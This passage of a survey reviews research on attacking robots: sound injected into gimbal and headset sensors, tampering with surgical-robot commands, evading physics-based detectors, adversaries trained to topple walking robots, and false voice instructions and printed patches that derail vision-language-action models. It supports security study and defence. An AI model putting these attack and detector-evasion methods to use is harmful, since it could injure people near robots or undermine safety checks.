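The more sophisticated trackers mostly worked better for the attacker. When SORT failed, it often lost both people, which is only disruption. DaSiamRPN was less likely to lose something that looked like a person, so it usually followed the person the attacker had chosen. This counts as steering, but only within a narrow range, because the second person has to be close to the first.

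*Banshee* describes switching without an attack as negligible, but SORT switched in 11% of simulated trials in calm air and KCF in 18% of those with strong wind. Both rates are far below those under attack.

Across all the physical tests, the tracker switched targets in 79% of trials, and it either switched or lost its target in about 95%. Most of these trials took place on a bench. When the sound travelled through air, the speaker was about 10 centimetres below the gimbal. In the ten flight trials, a transducer touched the gimbal housing while the drone hovered at 5 metres. The drone's own tracker switched targets in six of these trials and failed in some way in eight. Nobody took over a drone in flight with a distant loudspeaker. The scenes contained only two people. The conference's reviewers also questioned whether other gimbals would have an axis as sensitive as the one in this gimbal.

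### Position estimates from a camera and an IMU

A second kind of sensor can prevent much of the error that a false reading would cause. Extended-reality headsets, like many robots, estimate their pose (position and orientation) by combining camera images with IMU readings. *Siren Song* first added false accelerations to recordings and fed the altered recordings to ORB-SLAM3, a widely used program that builds a map and locates the device in it.

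In one recording, a person walked about 4 metres in 10 seconds. A constant false acceleration of 2.1 metres per second squared put the final position off by 1.1 metres. An IMU used by itself would have done far worse, since

½ × 2.1 × 10² = 105 metres

The camera images therefore removed about 99% of the potential error. Roughly doubling the false acceleration to 4.1 metres per second squared increased the final error only to 1.8 metres.

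Sensor fusion also made the direction of the error harder to predict. False accelerations along the forward axis shifted the estimated position up or down. An attacker would have to practice on the same system to learn which false reading produces which error, and the result could still depend on the camera images.

Above a certain attack strength, the camera and IMU readings differed so much that ORB-SLAM3 lost track of its position. Its recovery procedure then started a new map and reset the position to zero, as if the person had jumped back to the starting point. *Siren Song* calls this "snapback".

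OpenVINS, the pose estimator in another open-source system, had no such reset. It tolerated a constant false acceleration of 1 metre per second squared with a small offset, but at 2 metres per second squared its estimated position diverged without limit. In another test, the false readings lasted for only a tenth of the recording and seemed harmless at first, but long after they stopped, the position error began to grow exponentially. *Siren Song* attributes this to errors that accumulated in the estimator. Normal behaviour during an attack therefore does not prove that the attack has failed.

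The researchers tested a real headset, Microsoft's HoloLens 2, with a portable speaker 5 to 10 centimetres away. They put the headset on a remote-controlled car to make its movements repeatable. When the car moved during the sound, the headset's estimated position snapped back in more than 90% of trials. When the car stood still, the sound had no such effect, perhaps because the software filtered out the disturbance as noise. The attack also failed below about half the speaker's maximum volume. A second headset, the Meta Quest 3, showed no clear resonance.

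The researchers made virtual objects drift or reappear in the wrong place, but they did not gain full control of the pose. If a robot had a similar reset, its estimated position might suddenly jump to the start of its map while the robot was in another room. Its planner would choose a route from the wrong place, which could send the robot into a wall or a flight of stairs. The attacker could predict the false position but could not choose a different one.

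### Changing the commands of a surgical robot

False sensor readings make a controller choose the wrong movement. An attacker who can alter commands can change the movement directly, as experiments on the Raven II showed. The Raven II is a research robot with surgical arms that a person moves from a console, possibly over a long distance.

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, attacked the network link between the console and the robot. They altered, delayed and dropped the operator's commands, and could override the operator completely. A person watching the arms on a screen may correct a small change in direction. Delay makes such corrections harder, because the person sees the result of each movement too late. Replacing the operator's commands counts as "command" on the scale of leverage.

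The researchers could also abuse the emergency stop, even though it worked as designed each time. A single malicious message was enough to trigger it, and repeated stops would make it impossible to continue an operation. Encryption and authentication are the obvious defences against an outsider on the network, but they must be fast enough not to delay the arms.

They would not have helped in the next experiment. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) assumed that malware was already running on the robot's control computer. The malware waited until the robot was in use, then changed commands after the robot's software had checked them but before they reached the motors, so the checks gave little protection. The arms jumped suddenly, or the robot halted mid-task.

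Their defence used a model of the arm's dynamics to predict in real time how each motor command would move the arm, so it could block a dangerous command before the motors carried it out. On the Raven II, it detected and stopped malicious commands with an average accuracy of 90%. That is useful as an additional layer of protection, but a surgeon would need a much lower error rate, since a missed attack could injure the patient and a false alarm could interrupt the operation.

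### Comparing readings with physics

Similar models can reveal false sensor readings. *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed control invariants, relationships that should hold between a vehicle's commands and its movement. For example, a drone that speeds up its left rotors should roll to the right by a predictable amount. Engineers fit equations to recordings of normal trips, and the vehicle compares its measured behaviour with what the equations predict.

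The detector adds up the errors over a period of time, since wind or a worn motor can cause a brief mismatch:

alarm if the sum of |predicted value − measured value| exceeds a threshold

*Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) gives an example in which the alarm threshold for a drone's roll angle is a total error of 91 degrees over 2.6 seconds. If the software made 26 comparisons in that time, an error of just under 3.5 degrees in each would not trigger the alarm.

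In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) developed a related defence that uses nonlinear equations of motion for each type of vehicle. These can describe large movements better than linear equations, and a more accurate model permits a lower threshold. *Banshee* argues that such methods suit gimbals poorly, because friction and the gimbal's own nonlinear controller make its movement hard to predict. Humanoids present a similar problem, because a slightly slippery floor can change how the whole body responds to the same motor command.

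A camera can provide a check on the gyroscope without a model of the motors. Visual odometry estimates how a camera has moved from the way the scene shifts between images. During the attack on the gimbal, the gyroscope's reading stays near zero while the images show the camera turning. *Banshee* suggests this check as a defence that manufacturers could add through a software update, but did not test it. An attacker might also mislead the visual estimate, for example by changing the scene.

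*Banshee* proposes that a drone respond to a detected attack by limiting how fast its gimbal can turn, or by hovering or landing. The speed limit reduced the attack's success in the paper's tests, but it would also make the camera worse at following people who really do move fast.

### Staying below the threshold

Dash and colleagues designed attacks to evade both control invariants and detectors based on an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems. They tested the attacks on simulated vehicles, a real drone and a real rover. Their software learned the detector's thresholds by observing the vehicle, typically over five to seven missions. The attacker needed repeated access to the vehicle's data, but didn't have to know the detector's equations in advance.

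One attack added small errors to the sensor readings and kept the total below the alarm threshold. Over a 5-kilometre mission, this could take a drone more than 100 metres off its path, about as far as a constant heading error of about 1.1 degrees would. The bounds from control theory explain why such errors can add up in a vehicle's position even though the detector never measures a large one.

Another attack occasionally delayed sensor readings, with pauses between delays to keep the detector's running total from growing too large. The attack made rover missions take over 50% longer, a disruption that a warehouse operator might mistake for a mechanical fault.

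The third attack began when the vehicle changed its mode of operation, for example from flying to landing. The equations predict such transitions poorly, so the detector needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. Malicious code on the vehicle altered the motor signals while staying below that threshold, and could make a drone crash while landing. A detector built for one phase of a humanoid's walk might have the same weakness in the next, although Dash and colleagues did not test legged robots.

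These results show that physics-based detectors can miss harmful attacks. The attacks required precise changes to digital readings or commands, so the results do not show that a person with a loudspeaker could evade such a detector.

Three years before *Out of Control*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) argued that counting detected attacks is the wrong way to judge a detector. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, they assume that the attacker knows the detector and stays just below its threshold. They judge a detector by how much damage such an attacker can do in a given time and how often it raises a false alarm.

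Suppose two detectors each raise one false alarm a month and catch every crude attack. An attacker who stays undetected can push a robot off course by 1 centimetre a second under the first detector and by 10 centimetres a second under the second. After a minute, the robot could be 60 centimetres off course under the first and 6 metres off under the second. Both detectors would get the same conventional detection score, but only the first might keep a robot inside a wide corridor until it passes its next reliable landmark.

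By this standard, an alarm can still be useful even if an attack evades it. The 100-metre deviation could ruin a parcel delivery but be harmless on a flight over open sea. Urbina and colleagues found that many earlier detectors did little to limit hidden attacks, but that choosing and configuring a detector well could reduce the damage in several cases. They worked on industrial plants, where engineers often know the normal process well. A robot that walks through unfamiliar rooms will need looser thresholds, so a hidden attack is likely to be able to do more damage.

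### When feedback helps the attacker

Feedback from a source the attacker has not falsified, such as the camera images in the ORB-SLAM3 recordings, reduces the attack's effect. The benefit depends on how quickly the correct data arrives and how much weight the estimator gives it. For example, a balancing robot may fall before a slow camera measurement can correct its tilt.

If a control loop relies on one sensor and that sensor gives a false reading, feedback carries the error into the machine's motion. A heavy body can't follow a rapid oscillation, so the motors mostly work to little effect and the machine may lose control. The body follows a slow error more closely because the motors have time to move it. Sound mostly produces oscillations, which is another reason it disrupts machines more easily than it steers them.

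An attacker who can measure the machine's response can partly overcome this, as *Banshee* did by reversing the tone. But the attacker can only steer a machine that keeps working long enough. A gimbal stays attached to its drone however badly it points, while a drone with a false roll reading may crash within seconds. Better balance could therefore keep a humanoid from falling but also give an attacker more time to steer it. None of these experiments tested this on a walking robot.

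## Attacks on learned walking controllers

Many walking robots now keep their balance with a learned policy, and short sequences of small false readings and commands can make these robots fall. Researchers found these sequences by training a second neural network to search for them in simulation. They then fed the false values directly into the robot's software, which is much easier than producing them through a real sensor.

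### Why random noise is a weak test

Engineers usually train a walking policy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. At each step, the simulator computes the movement that the policy's output causes and awards a reward r, for example for following the velocity command. The training program adjusts the network to increase the average of

r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes earlier rewards count for more.

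Because no simulator matches a real robot exactly, engineers vary friction, sensor noise and other conditions at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, trained a policy for the humanoid Digit with random pushes of 200 to 800 newtons, each lasting 20 milliseconds. Each time step had a 1% chance of a push, or about one push every two seconds at 50 time steps a second.

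A policy that survives training with random disturbances may still fail when an attacker chooses them. Suppose a robot falls only if its tilt reading is wrong in a particular direction at each of 20 consecutive steps. If each error is equally likely to be in either direction, this pattern occurs about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). An attacker who knows the pattern can use it every time. Training does little to remove the weakness, because it maximises the average reward and such a rare fall hardly changes the average.

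### A network trained to make a robot fall

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained an adversary against policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The adversary received the same observations as the walking policy and could alter some of the policy's inputs or push the robot. At each step it earned

−1 while the robot had not failed + c₁ × g + c₂ × (ωₓ² + ωᵧ²) + c₃ × excess torque

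The −1 encourages the adversary to end the walk quickly. g rises from −1 when the robot is upright to 1 when it is on its back. ωₓ and ωᵧ are the speeds at which the robot rolls and pitches. Excess torque measures how far the joints exceed their limits, and the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ weight the terms.

A simpler method is to reward the adversary whenever the walking policy loses reward. When Shi and colleagues tried this, the adversary made the robot walk badly but did not make it fall. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still uses this reward against a simulated quadruped, because it requires no extra hand-designed reward terms.

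Left to itself, the adversary tended to switch abruptly between the largest positive and negative values. Real estimation errors rarely do that, so Shi and colleagues added a penalty for abrupt behaviour:

penalty = λ × ‖θ₁‖ × ‖θ₂‖ × …

Here ‖θᵢ‖ measures the size of the weights in layer i of the adversary's network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product limits how sharply the network's output can change when its input changes slightly, so a smaller product makes the attack smoother.

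The first target was a minimal policy that walks the robot without any view of the terrain. The adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests with random pushes, one of which always pushed at full strength, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the trained adversary made the robot fall every time. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, by pushing it and changing its commands, and only three succeeded. The quickest of the three averaged 4 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary limited to five changes a second.

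The second target was a much stronger policy by Miki and colleagues, which a team had used in an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It also reads the height of the surrounding ground. The adversary could make three kinds of change:

- false roll, pitch and heading of up to 3 degrees
- false velocity commands of up to 0.5 metres per second, and turning commands of up to 0.5 radians per second
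- forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet

None of these values could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in one step of 0.02 seconds, so a false tilt needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3 degrees. Shi and colleagues considered 3 degrees realistic because ANYmal's own state estimator was sometimes wrong by almost that much on a flat indoor floor. They excluded errors in the joint encoders, the sensors that measure joint angles, because modern encoders are very accurate. Excluding them is reasonable for natural faults, but an intruder on the robot's computer could also falsify joint angles.

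Within these limits, the adversary could topple the robot with any two of false orientation data, false commands and pushes, but not with any one alone.

Shi and colleagues then tested false orientation data and commands on a real ANYmal on flat ground. They left out the pushes because they could not reproduce them accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance, and the researchers stopped the test just before it fell to avoid damage. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, it stayed up, as it had in simulation. This agreement suggests that the weakness found in simulation also exists on the real robot, but the demonstration used only one robot and the researchers gave no failure rate.

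The attack is less alarming than it sounds, because an attacker with access to the velocity commands already has considerable control over the robot. The new finding is that commands within the normal range can contribute to a fall when the orientation is also slightly wrong. In simulation, the adversary used its commands to turn the robot at the edge of a staircase before making it fall.

The falls are mostly disruption, but the adversary's designer can partly choose the type of failure. Shi and colleagues changed the weights in the reward to produce adversaries that made the body hit a front leg or that overloaded a knee motor. They did not train one to move the robot to a chosen place through false orientation data alone, so it is not known whether this method could steer a robot.

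### Attacking a humanoid only when it is vulnerable

A walking humanoid is easier to upset at some moments than at others. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained an adversary to find those moments on a simulated Unitree G1. At each step the robot carries out

action = policy(state + b × δₛ) + b × δₐ

where δₛ is the false addition to the readings and δₐ the addition to the policy's output. The adversary chooses both, and sets b to 1 to attack or 0 to wait. Each attack costs it a fixed amount of reward, so it learns to attack only when that is likely to pay off. In one run it did nothing while the robot crossed flat ground, then made a few changes as the robot began to climb stairs, and the robot fell.

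Policies trained with random noise completed 94.4% of simulated trials under random noise and none under this attack. But the adversary had far more access than the one used on ANYmal. It could alter the height map, the motor torques and the joint controllers' settings, and it received information that a real robot does not have, such as its exact speed. This access makes the adversary useful for finding weaknesses, but it does not realistically represent an outsider attacking with a loudspeaker.

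### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training helped in both studies. Shi and colleagues retrained the Miki policy in simulation, with a 5% chance that a robot would face the adversary instead of random disturbances. A newly trained adversary then failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The retrained policy also withstood the new attack on the real robot while an operator pushed the robot. The policy followed commands about as accurately as before.

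Zhang and colleagues alternately trained the humanoid's walking policy and its adversary. The resulting policies completed 95.7% of simulated trials under attack. An adversary that attacked at every step was less useful for training because it made the walking policy too cautious and worsened its performance when undisturbed.

On the real G1, Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary walking on difficult ground, with 20 trials per surface.

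| Surface | Trained with random noise | Trained with selective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Across all five surfaces, successes rose from 64 to 90 in 100 trials, though the difference on grass was only three trials and could be chance. The adversarially trained policy also completed a 48-second dance, while the policy trained with random noise became unstable after 26 seconds. These results show that adversarial training made the real humanoid walk better, but nobody tested how well it resists attacks.

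A failed second attack does not prove that a policy is safe. In a deliberately simple experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a policy to withstand pushes to the left, and a new adversary toppled it with pushes to the right. A second round of training fixed that weakness too. They acknowledge that their search is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

### Learned and model-based controllers compared

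In several experiments, researchers have given the same push to a robot running a learned policy and to one running a model-based controller, which computes movements from equations. In *MOBIUS* (2025), a model-based controller for a two-legged robot failed when a disturbance changed the standing robot's velocity by about 0.05 metres per second, while a learned policy withstood a change of 0.25 metres per second. The robot's asymmetric build is hard to describe with equations, which favours the learned policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) reports that the two-legged robot Cassie crashed after a sideways disturbance when it ran a model-based controller used by its manufacturer. In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a learned policy outperformed the manufacturer's controller for the robot Digit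 in three simulated settings. Each paper presents a new learned policy, so its choice of tests may favour that policy.

Weng, Castillo and colleagues used a more repeatable test in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023). They used a ram driven by compressed air to strike a Digit robot walking in place, and compared three controllers, one with a learned planner. The best controller withstood about as much momentum as an Olympic boxer's straight punch delivers. Harder blows did not always have worse outcomes. Timing may explain part of this, because the blows could land at any point in the robot's step, and an attacker would exploit that by choosing when to strike.

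A controller's resistance to pushes is only indirect evidence of how well it handles false sensor readings, because the sensors still measure the robot's movement correctly after a push. *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2023) argues that training with simulated sensor noise helps learned policies cope with estimation errors better than model-based controllers do, but this argument is about natural errors, not ones caused by an attacker.

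Shi and colleagues came closest to directly comparing learned and model-based controllers. They also attacked a model-based controller on a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped, and false orientation data and commands within the same limits made it fail too. The weakness is therefore not unique to neural networks. The result does not show which kind of controller is more vulnerable, because the two kinds ran on different robots and Shi and colleagues give no failure rates for the A1.

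### From false numbers to a real sensor

Nobody appears to have published a test of signal injection on a walking robot. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, surveyed work up to the end of 2025 and found only "a handful" of experiments directly applicable to quadrupeds. The survey's four examples concern remote control, software flaws and a language model, and none involves aiming sound, light or radio at a sensor. For humanoids, Surve and colleagues infer the danger to the IMU from acoustic experiments on drones and individual sensors.

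Some current policies would receive a false IMU reading quite directly. The humanoid policy in Lee, Lee and colleagues' *ADP* (2026) takes IMU signals, the direction of gravity, joint measurements, its previous actions and the velocity command as inputs. It has no camera image to check its tilt against. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, altered the orientation after the state estimator had computed it, so a real attack on the IMU would first have to corrupt the estimator's output.

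Producing a large enough error may be easier than maintaining it. Sound caused errors of at least 0.1 g in the accelerometers that Trippel and colleagues counted as vulnerable. In an estimator that relied on the accelerometer alone, a false sideways acceleration of 0.1 g would produce a tilt error of about 6 degrees. A real estimator also uses the gyroscope, so the attacker would probably have to maintain the false acceleration for some time.

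Timing is much harder. Both adversaries read the robot's state and could adjust their false values at every step, whereas people in the acoustic experiments had to tune each tone slowly by hand. An outsider would be more likely to try to cause a larger, cruder error, which neither study tested because both kept their false values within set limits. Sabouri estimates that corrupted sensor data would destabilise a quadruped in less than 50 milliseconds, but ANYmal stayed up with orientation errors of up to 2 degrees, so the size of the error matters.

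An attacker can sometimes make a policy fail without falsifying anything. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents for simulated humanoids in a game where one robot tries to run past another. The trained opponent never stood up, but it won 86% of games by lying in contorted positions, while a normal opponent won 47%. When the researchers hid the trained opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1%, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough. The attack works only on policies that observe other bodies, and many walking policies observe only the robot's own body.

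## Experiments on robots driven by vision-language-action models

VLA models rely on camera images, so a poster on a wall can affect them, though it cannot affect a walking policy that observes only the robot's own body. Researchers have made VLA-driven robots fail with lasers, radio interference, ultrasound, coloured lamps and printed patterns, in simulation and on real hardware. They usually counted completed tasks and did not measure where the robot moved instead, so their results are much stronger evidence that attackers can disrupt a robot than that they can control it. The real robots were all single arms doing tabletop tasks, so these experiments did not test physical humanoids.

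### Eight sensor attacks on four models

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test, which covers eight attacks from earlier research. The laboratory tests of cameras and microphones mostly explain the physics of these attacks. Six target the camera: laser glare, a projected image, coloured laser stripes, two effects of radio interference, and blur caused by ultrasound. The other two target the microphone through which the robot receives its instructions. One drowns out the user with noise, and the other adds a false instruction after the real one.

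The researchers first recorded or modelled what each attack does to a picture or a sound, then applied the effect to the inputs of a simulated robot. For laser glare they used

attacked image = (1 − α) × original image + α × recorded glare

with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for a weak, medium or strong attack. In a strong attack, two objects whose brightness differs by 100 levels end up only 10 levels apart. Radio interference can also truncate an image. To simulate this, the researchers cut out a band of the picture, moved the lower part up and filled the gap at the bottom with a copy of the last rows.

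The four models turn images into movement in different ways. OpenVLA outputs movements as a series of tokens, as a language model outputs words. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant, calculates movements directly with a small extra network and also uses several cameras and the robot's proprioception. π0 starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a smooth sequence of movements. π0-fast is a version of π0 that outputs tokens.

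Lu and colleagues fine-tuned each model for LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks divided into four suites. Spatial rearranges the same objects, Object varies the objects, Goal changes the task but not the scene, and Long contains tasks with many steps. The researchers then attacked a real Franka arm, fitted with two cameras and a microphone, that had to pick up a block and place it somewhere else.

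Each cell below gives the average success rate over the four simulated suites, calculated from Lu and colleagues' results, followed by the number of successes in ten trials on the real arm. The simulated camera attacks are the strong versions.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%; 5 | 97%; 8 | 94%; 10 | 86%; 10 |
| Laser glare | 0%; 0 | 48%; 0 | 53%; 0 | 61%; 0 |
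| Projected image | 39%; 0 | 93%; 1 | 91%; 1 | 84%; 0 |
| Coloured laser stripes | 6%; 0 | 83%; 0 | 76%; 3 | 78%; 0 |
| Radio interference, colour strips | 46%; 0 | 96%; 0 | 93%; 6 | 84%; 0 |
| Radio interference, truncated image | 2%; 0 | 66%; 0 | 76%; 0 | 76%; 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0%; 0 | 45%; 0 | 61%; 1 | 68%; 0 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0%; 0 | 62%; 7 | 18%; 0 | 38%; 3 |
| False instruction added | 47%; 3 | 2%; 0 | 78%; 9 | 86%; 9 |

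In simulation, the same attack could make one model fail at most tasks and barely affect another. Even weak blur cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 2% and 11%, depending on the suite, while OpenVLA-OFT still completed 90% to 98% of its tasks. Resistance to blur also depended on the task. Under strong blur, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 91% of trials on the Spatial suite but 9% on the Object suite, so an average across suites is a poor guide to how well it resists blur on a particular task.

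### False and missing instructions

The microphone attacks, which gave the robot a false instruction not to move, changed the ranking of the models. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 7% on the Spatial suite and to zero on the other three, whereas π0 still completed 57% to 92% of its tasks. π0-fast did worse than normal only on the Goal suite.

Of the eight attacks, only this one could reach the level of command. OpenVLA-OFT's failures are consistent with it obeying the attacker, but the success rate cannot confirm this, because an arm that moved to the wrong place would also fail. An order to stay still is also easy to carry out, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could make the robot open a drawer and take out a knife.

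The researchers simulated a drowned-out instruction by replacing its text with the word "None". The damage was greatest on the Goal suite, where no model completed more than about 10% of its tasks. Every task in that suite has the same scene, so a model can't tell from the image what the user wants. On the Object suite, where each scene belongs to one task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98% of trials without any instruction.

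An attacker can also make a robot fail by slightly rewording its instructions. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) used white-box access to OpenVLA to search for harmful rewordings. One version of the attack replaced the name of an object with a vaguer expression such as "it", and the simulated robot failed 74% of its tasks. In Lu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed only about a quarter of its tasks when it was not under attack.

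### Why some models withstood more

Lu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between the models but did not test each reason separately, for instance by removing a camera from one model and repeating the attacks. The four models differ in their sensors, their training and how they produce movements.

One suggestion is that extra cameras and proprioception helped OpenVLA-OFT and the π0 models cope with damaged images. This is plausible, since joint measurements give the position of the arm even if the picture is unclear, though not the position of an object such as a cup. That may be why OpenVLA-OFT, which had the same cameras and joint measurements on every suite, did so badly under blur on the Object suite, where it has to recognise different objects.

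The explanation for OpenVLA-OFT's response to false instructions is more specific. OpenVLA-OFT contains a module called FiLM, which adjusts each feature that the network extracts from an image:

adjusted feature = γ × feature + β

The network calculates γ and β from the instruction, so the instruction affects how the model processes the whole image. This helps the model follow the user's instructions and would also help it follow an attacker's. Lu and colleagues add that OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are more vulnerable because they are built on large language models, but π0 is also built on one, so this cannot be the whole reason.

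Lu and colleagues also suspect that the π0 models memorised which movements belong to which scene and instruction, and could therefore finish a task despite an attack. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, cite evidence of such memorisation on LIBERO. Four leading VLA models completed at least 90% of the original tasks but almost none in LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark with small changes to the tasks and the positions of objects.

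But memorised scenes alone do not explain π0's results. On the three suites where the scene reveals the task, π0's success fell to between 14% and 28% without an instruction, though it should have fallen little if the picture were enough for π0 to identify the task. OpenVLA-OFT, the model that a false instruction affected most, did much better without any instruction. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that π0 recognised the familiar first part of the altered instruction and gave little weight to the unfamiliar ending, whereas the single word "None" contained nothing familiar.

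### The gap between simulation and a real arm

Lu and colleagues report that their simulated and physical results align strongly. Their tables support this for the microphone attacks, where every model's success rate on the real arm was within 19 percentage points of the simulated average. That is a close match given only ten trials.

Simulated and physical results agree much less closely for the camera attacks. OpenVLA did badly in both settings. The other three models succeeded in about 74% of simulated trials under strong camera attacks but in only 12 of 180 trials on the real arm. With a truncated image, π0 had about 95% success on two simulated suites but failed all ten physical trials.

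The small sample cannot explain that difference. If π0's true success rate on the real arm were 95%, the chance of ten failures in a row would be less than one in a trillion. Even at 45%, its rate on the hardest simulated suite, the chance would be about one in 400. But with so few trials, chance could explain the smaller differences, such as π0's drop from ten successes to six with radio colour strips and OpenVLA's drop from five to three when the attacker added a false instruction.

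The real camera attacks did more damage, possibly because they were stronger than the simulated ones. Simulated glare always leaves some of the original contrast, which a neural network may still be able to use, whereas a real laser can saturate the camera's cells and leave none. The researchers also had only one hour of demonstrations for fine-tuning the models on the real arm, so the models may have been less reliable there even without an attack. The microphone attacks avoid most of these problems because a speech recogniser turns the sound into text before the model receives it, and the same wrong words are the same input in a simulator or a laboratory.

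A robot's resistance to simulated camera attacks is weak evidence that it is safe. In physical tests, Lu and colleagues saw grippers release objects early and arms collide with their surroundings, pick up the wrong object, or move erratically. The attackers did not choose which of these failures would happen.

### Printed patches

An attacker with an adversarial patch doesn't need a laser or a radio amplifier, but usually does need to know something about the model. The basic method is to paste a pattern into recorded camera images, calculate how it changes the model's output, and adjust the pattern many times to increase the change. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025), Taowen Wang and colleagues used an objective of this kind, which maximises the average of

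‖a − a′‖²

where a is the movement the model outputs for the normal image and a′ is the movement it outputs when the patch is in view.

A computed patch does far more damage than a random one. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) designed patches to capture the model's attention, the set of weights that determines how much each part of the image contributes to an output. The weights add up to 1, so if the patch receives 0.8, only 0.2 is left for the gripper, the target and everything else. Each patch was computed under many random rotations, sizes and lighting conditions so that it would still work after printing.

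In simulation, these patches made OpenVLA fail 100% of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT 98% and π0 63%. A random patch made them fail 50%, 20% and 19%, respectively. OpenVLA-OFT had coped well with many of Lu and colleagues' simulated camera attacks, but this tolerance of damaged images did not protect it from a pattern designed to exploit its weaknesses. Researchers found the same difference between random and chosen disturbances in experiments on walking policies.

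The patch can be fairly small. OpenVLA failed 70% to 80% of its simulated tasks when the patch covered 2% of the camera's view, and failed all of them when it covered 5%.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, studied an attacker who records only the start of a task, then computes one fixed patch for the rest of it. Patches computed from the first 30 images made OpenVLA fail 81% of simulated tasks on average. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. The attacker needs some access to the model's internals, including its attention weights, so this is not a black-box attack.

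Patches also work on real robots. Wang, Han and colleagues mounted an 18-centimetre square print facing the overhead camera in the workspace of an arm that ran OpenVLA. Yin and Zhang tested five tasks on another arm. Wang, Xu and Li (2026) used a third arm, also with OpenVLA, in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*.

| Study | Task | Trials per condition | Success without patch | Success with patch |
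|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues | Put a bottle into a pot | 50 | 72% | 12% |
| Wang, Han and colleagues | Move a toy tiger between bowls | 50 | 58% | 8% |
| Yin and Zhang | Average of five tasks | 500 | 72% | 23% |
| Wang, Xu and Li | Put a toy duck into a bowl | 20 | 95% | 25% |

These drops are much too large to be due to chance, but none of the three studies reports a physical trial with a meaningless print of the same size. In Yin and Zhang's simulations, a random patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23% to 50%. Part of the effect in the physical trials may therefore come from putting any large, colourful object in front of the robot, not from the computed pattern.

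### A patch that passes for the robot's arm

An attacker often cannot get a copy of the exact model a robot uses, so a patch that transfers to other tasks or models is more dangerous. Many robot makers could fine-tune the same public model, and an attacker might compute a patch on the public version and use it against all their robots.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2026) introduced a transferable patch that disrupts the model's internal image features and its matching of images to words. Wang, Xu and Li tested this method with patches they computed on only one LIBERO suite. OpenVLA failed every task on all four suites. π0's success rate fell to 53% on the suite used to compute its patch but was 97% on another suite, no worse than normal.

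Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, looked for a weakness that different models might share. They argue that a VLA model must find the robot's arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Researchers had noticed that patches computed only to cause wrong movements often came to resemble parts of a robot arm.

Suppose the model estimates the movement it needs as

movement = target position − apparent arm position

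If a robot is reaching for a cup 30 centimetres to the right of its gripper, but the model mistakes a patch 20 centimetres to the left of the gripper for the arm, it plans a movement of 50 centimetres and overshoots by 20. A VLA model does not explicitly calculate the distance this way, but the example shows why an error about the arm's position could spoil many different tasks.

The VLA-Hijack patch is designed to make the model's internal features for the real arm less like their normal values and to make the features at the patch resemble those of an arm. Without the first change, the attack hardly worked on other models, apparently because the real arm was still too prominent. The table shows the share of simulated tasks that failed, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. Fu and colleagues computed the patches in the last two columns on one version of OpenVLA.

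| Model | No patch | Random noise | Picture of an arm | Best older patch | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 26% | 32% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| UniVLA | 5% | 7% | 10% | 18% | 74% |
| CronusVLA | 8% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 21% |

The older patch, which maximised the error in OpenVLA's movements, hardly affected the other two models. VLA-Hijack transferred well to UniVLA but poorly to CronusVLA, which combines information from several successive images. Architecture does not fully explain the results, because on UniVLA the same patch caused 100% failure on the Object suite and 25% on the Goal suite.

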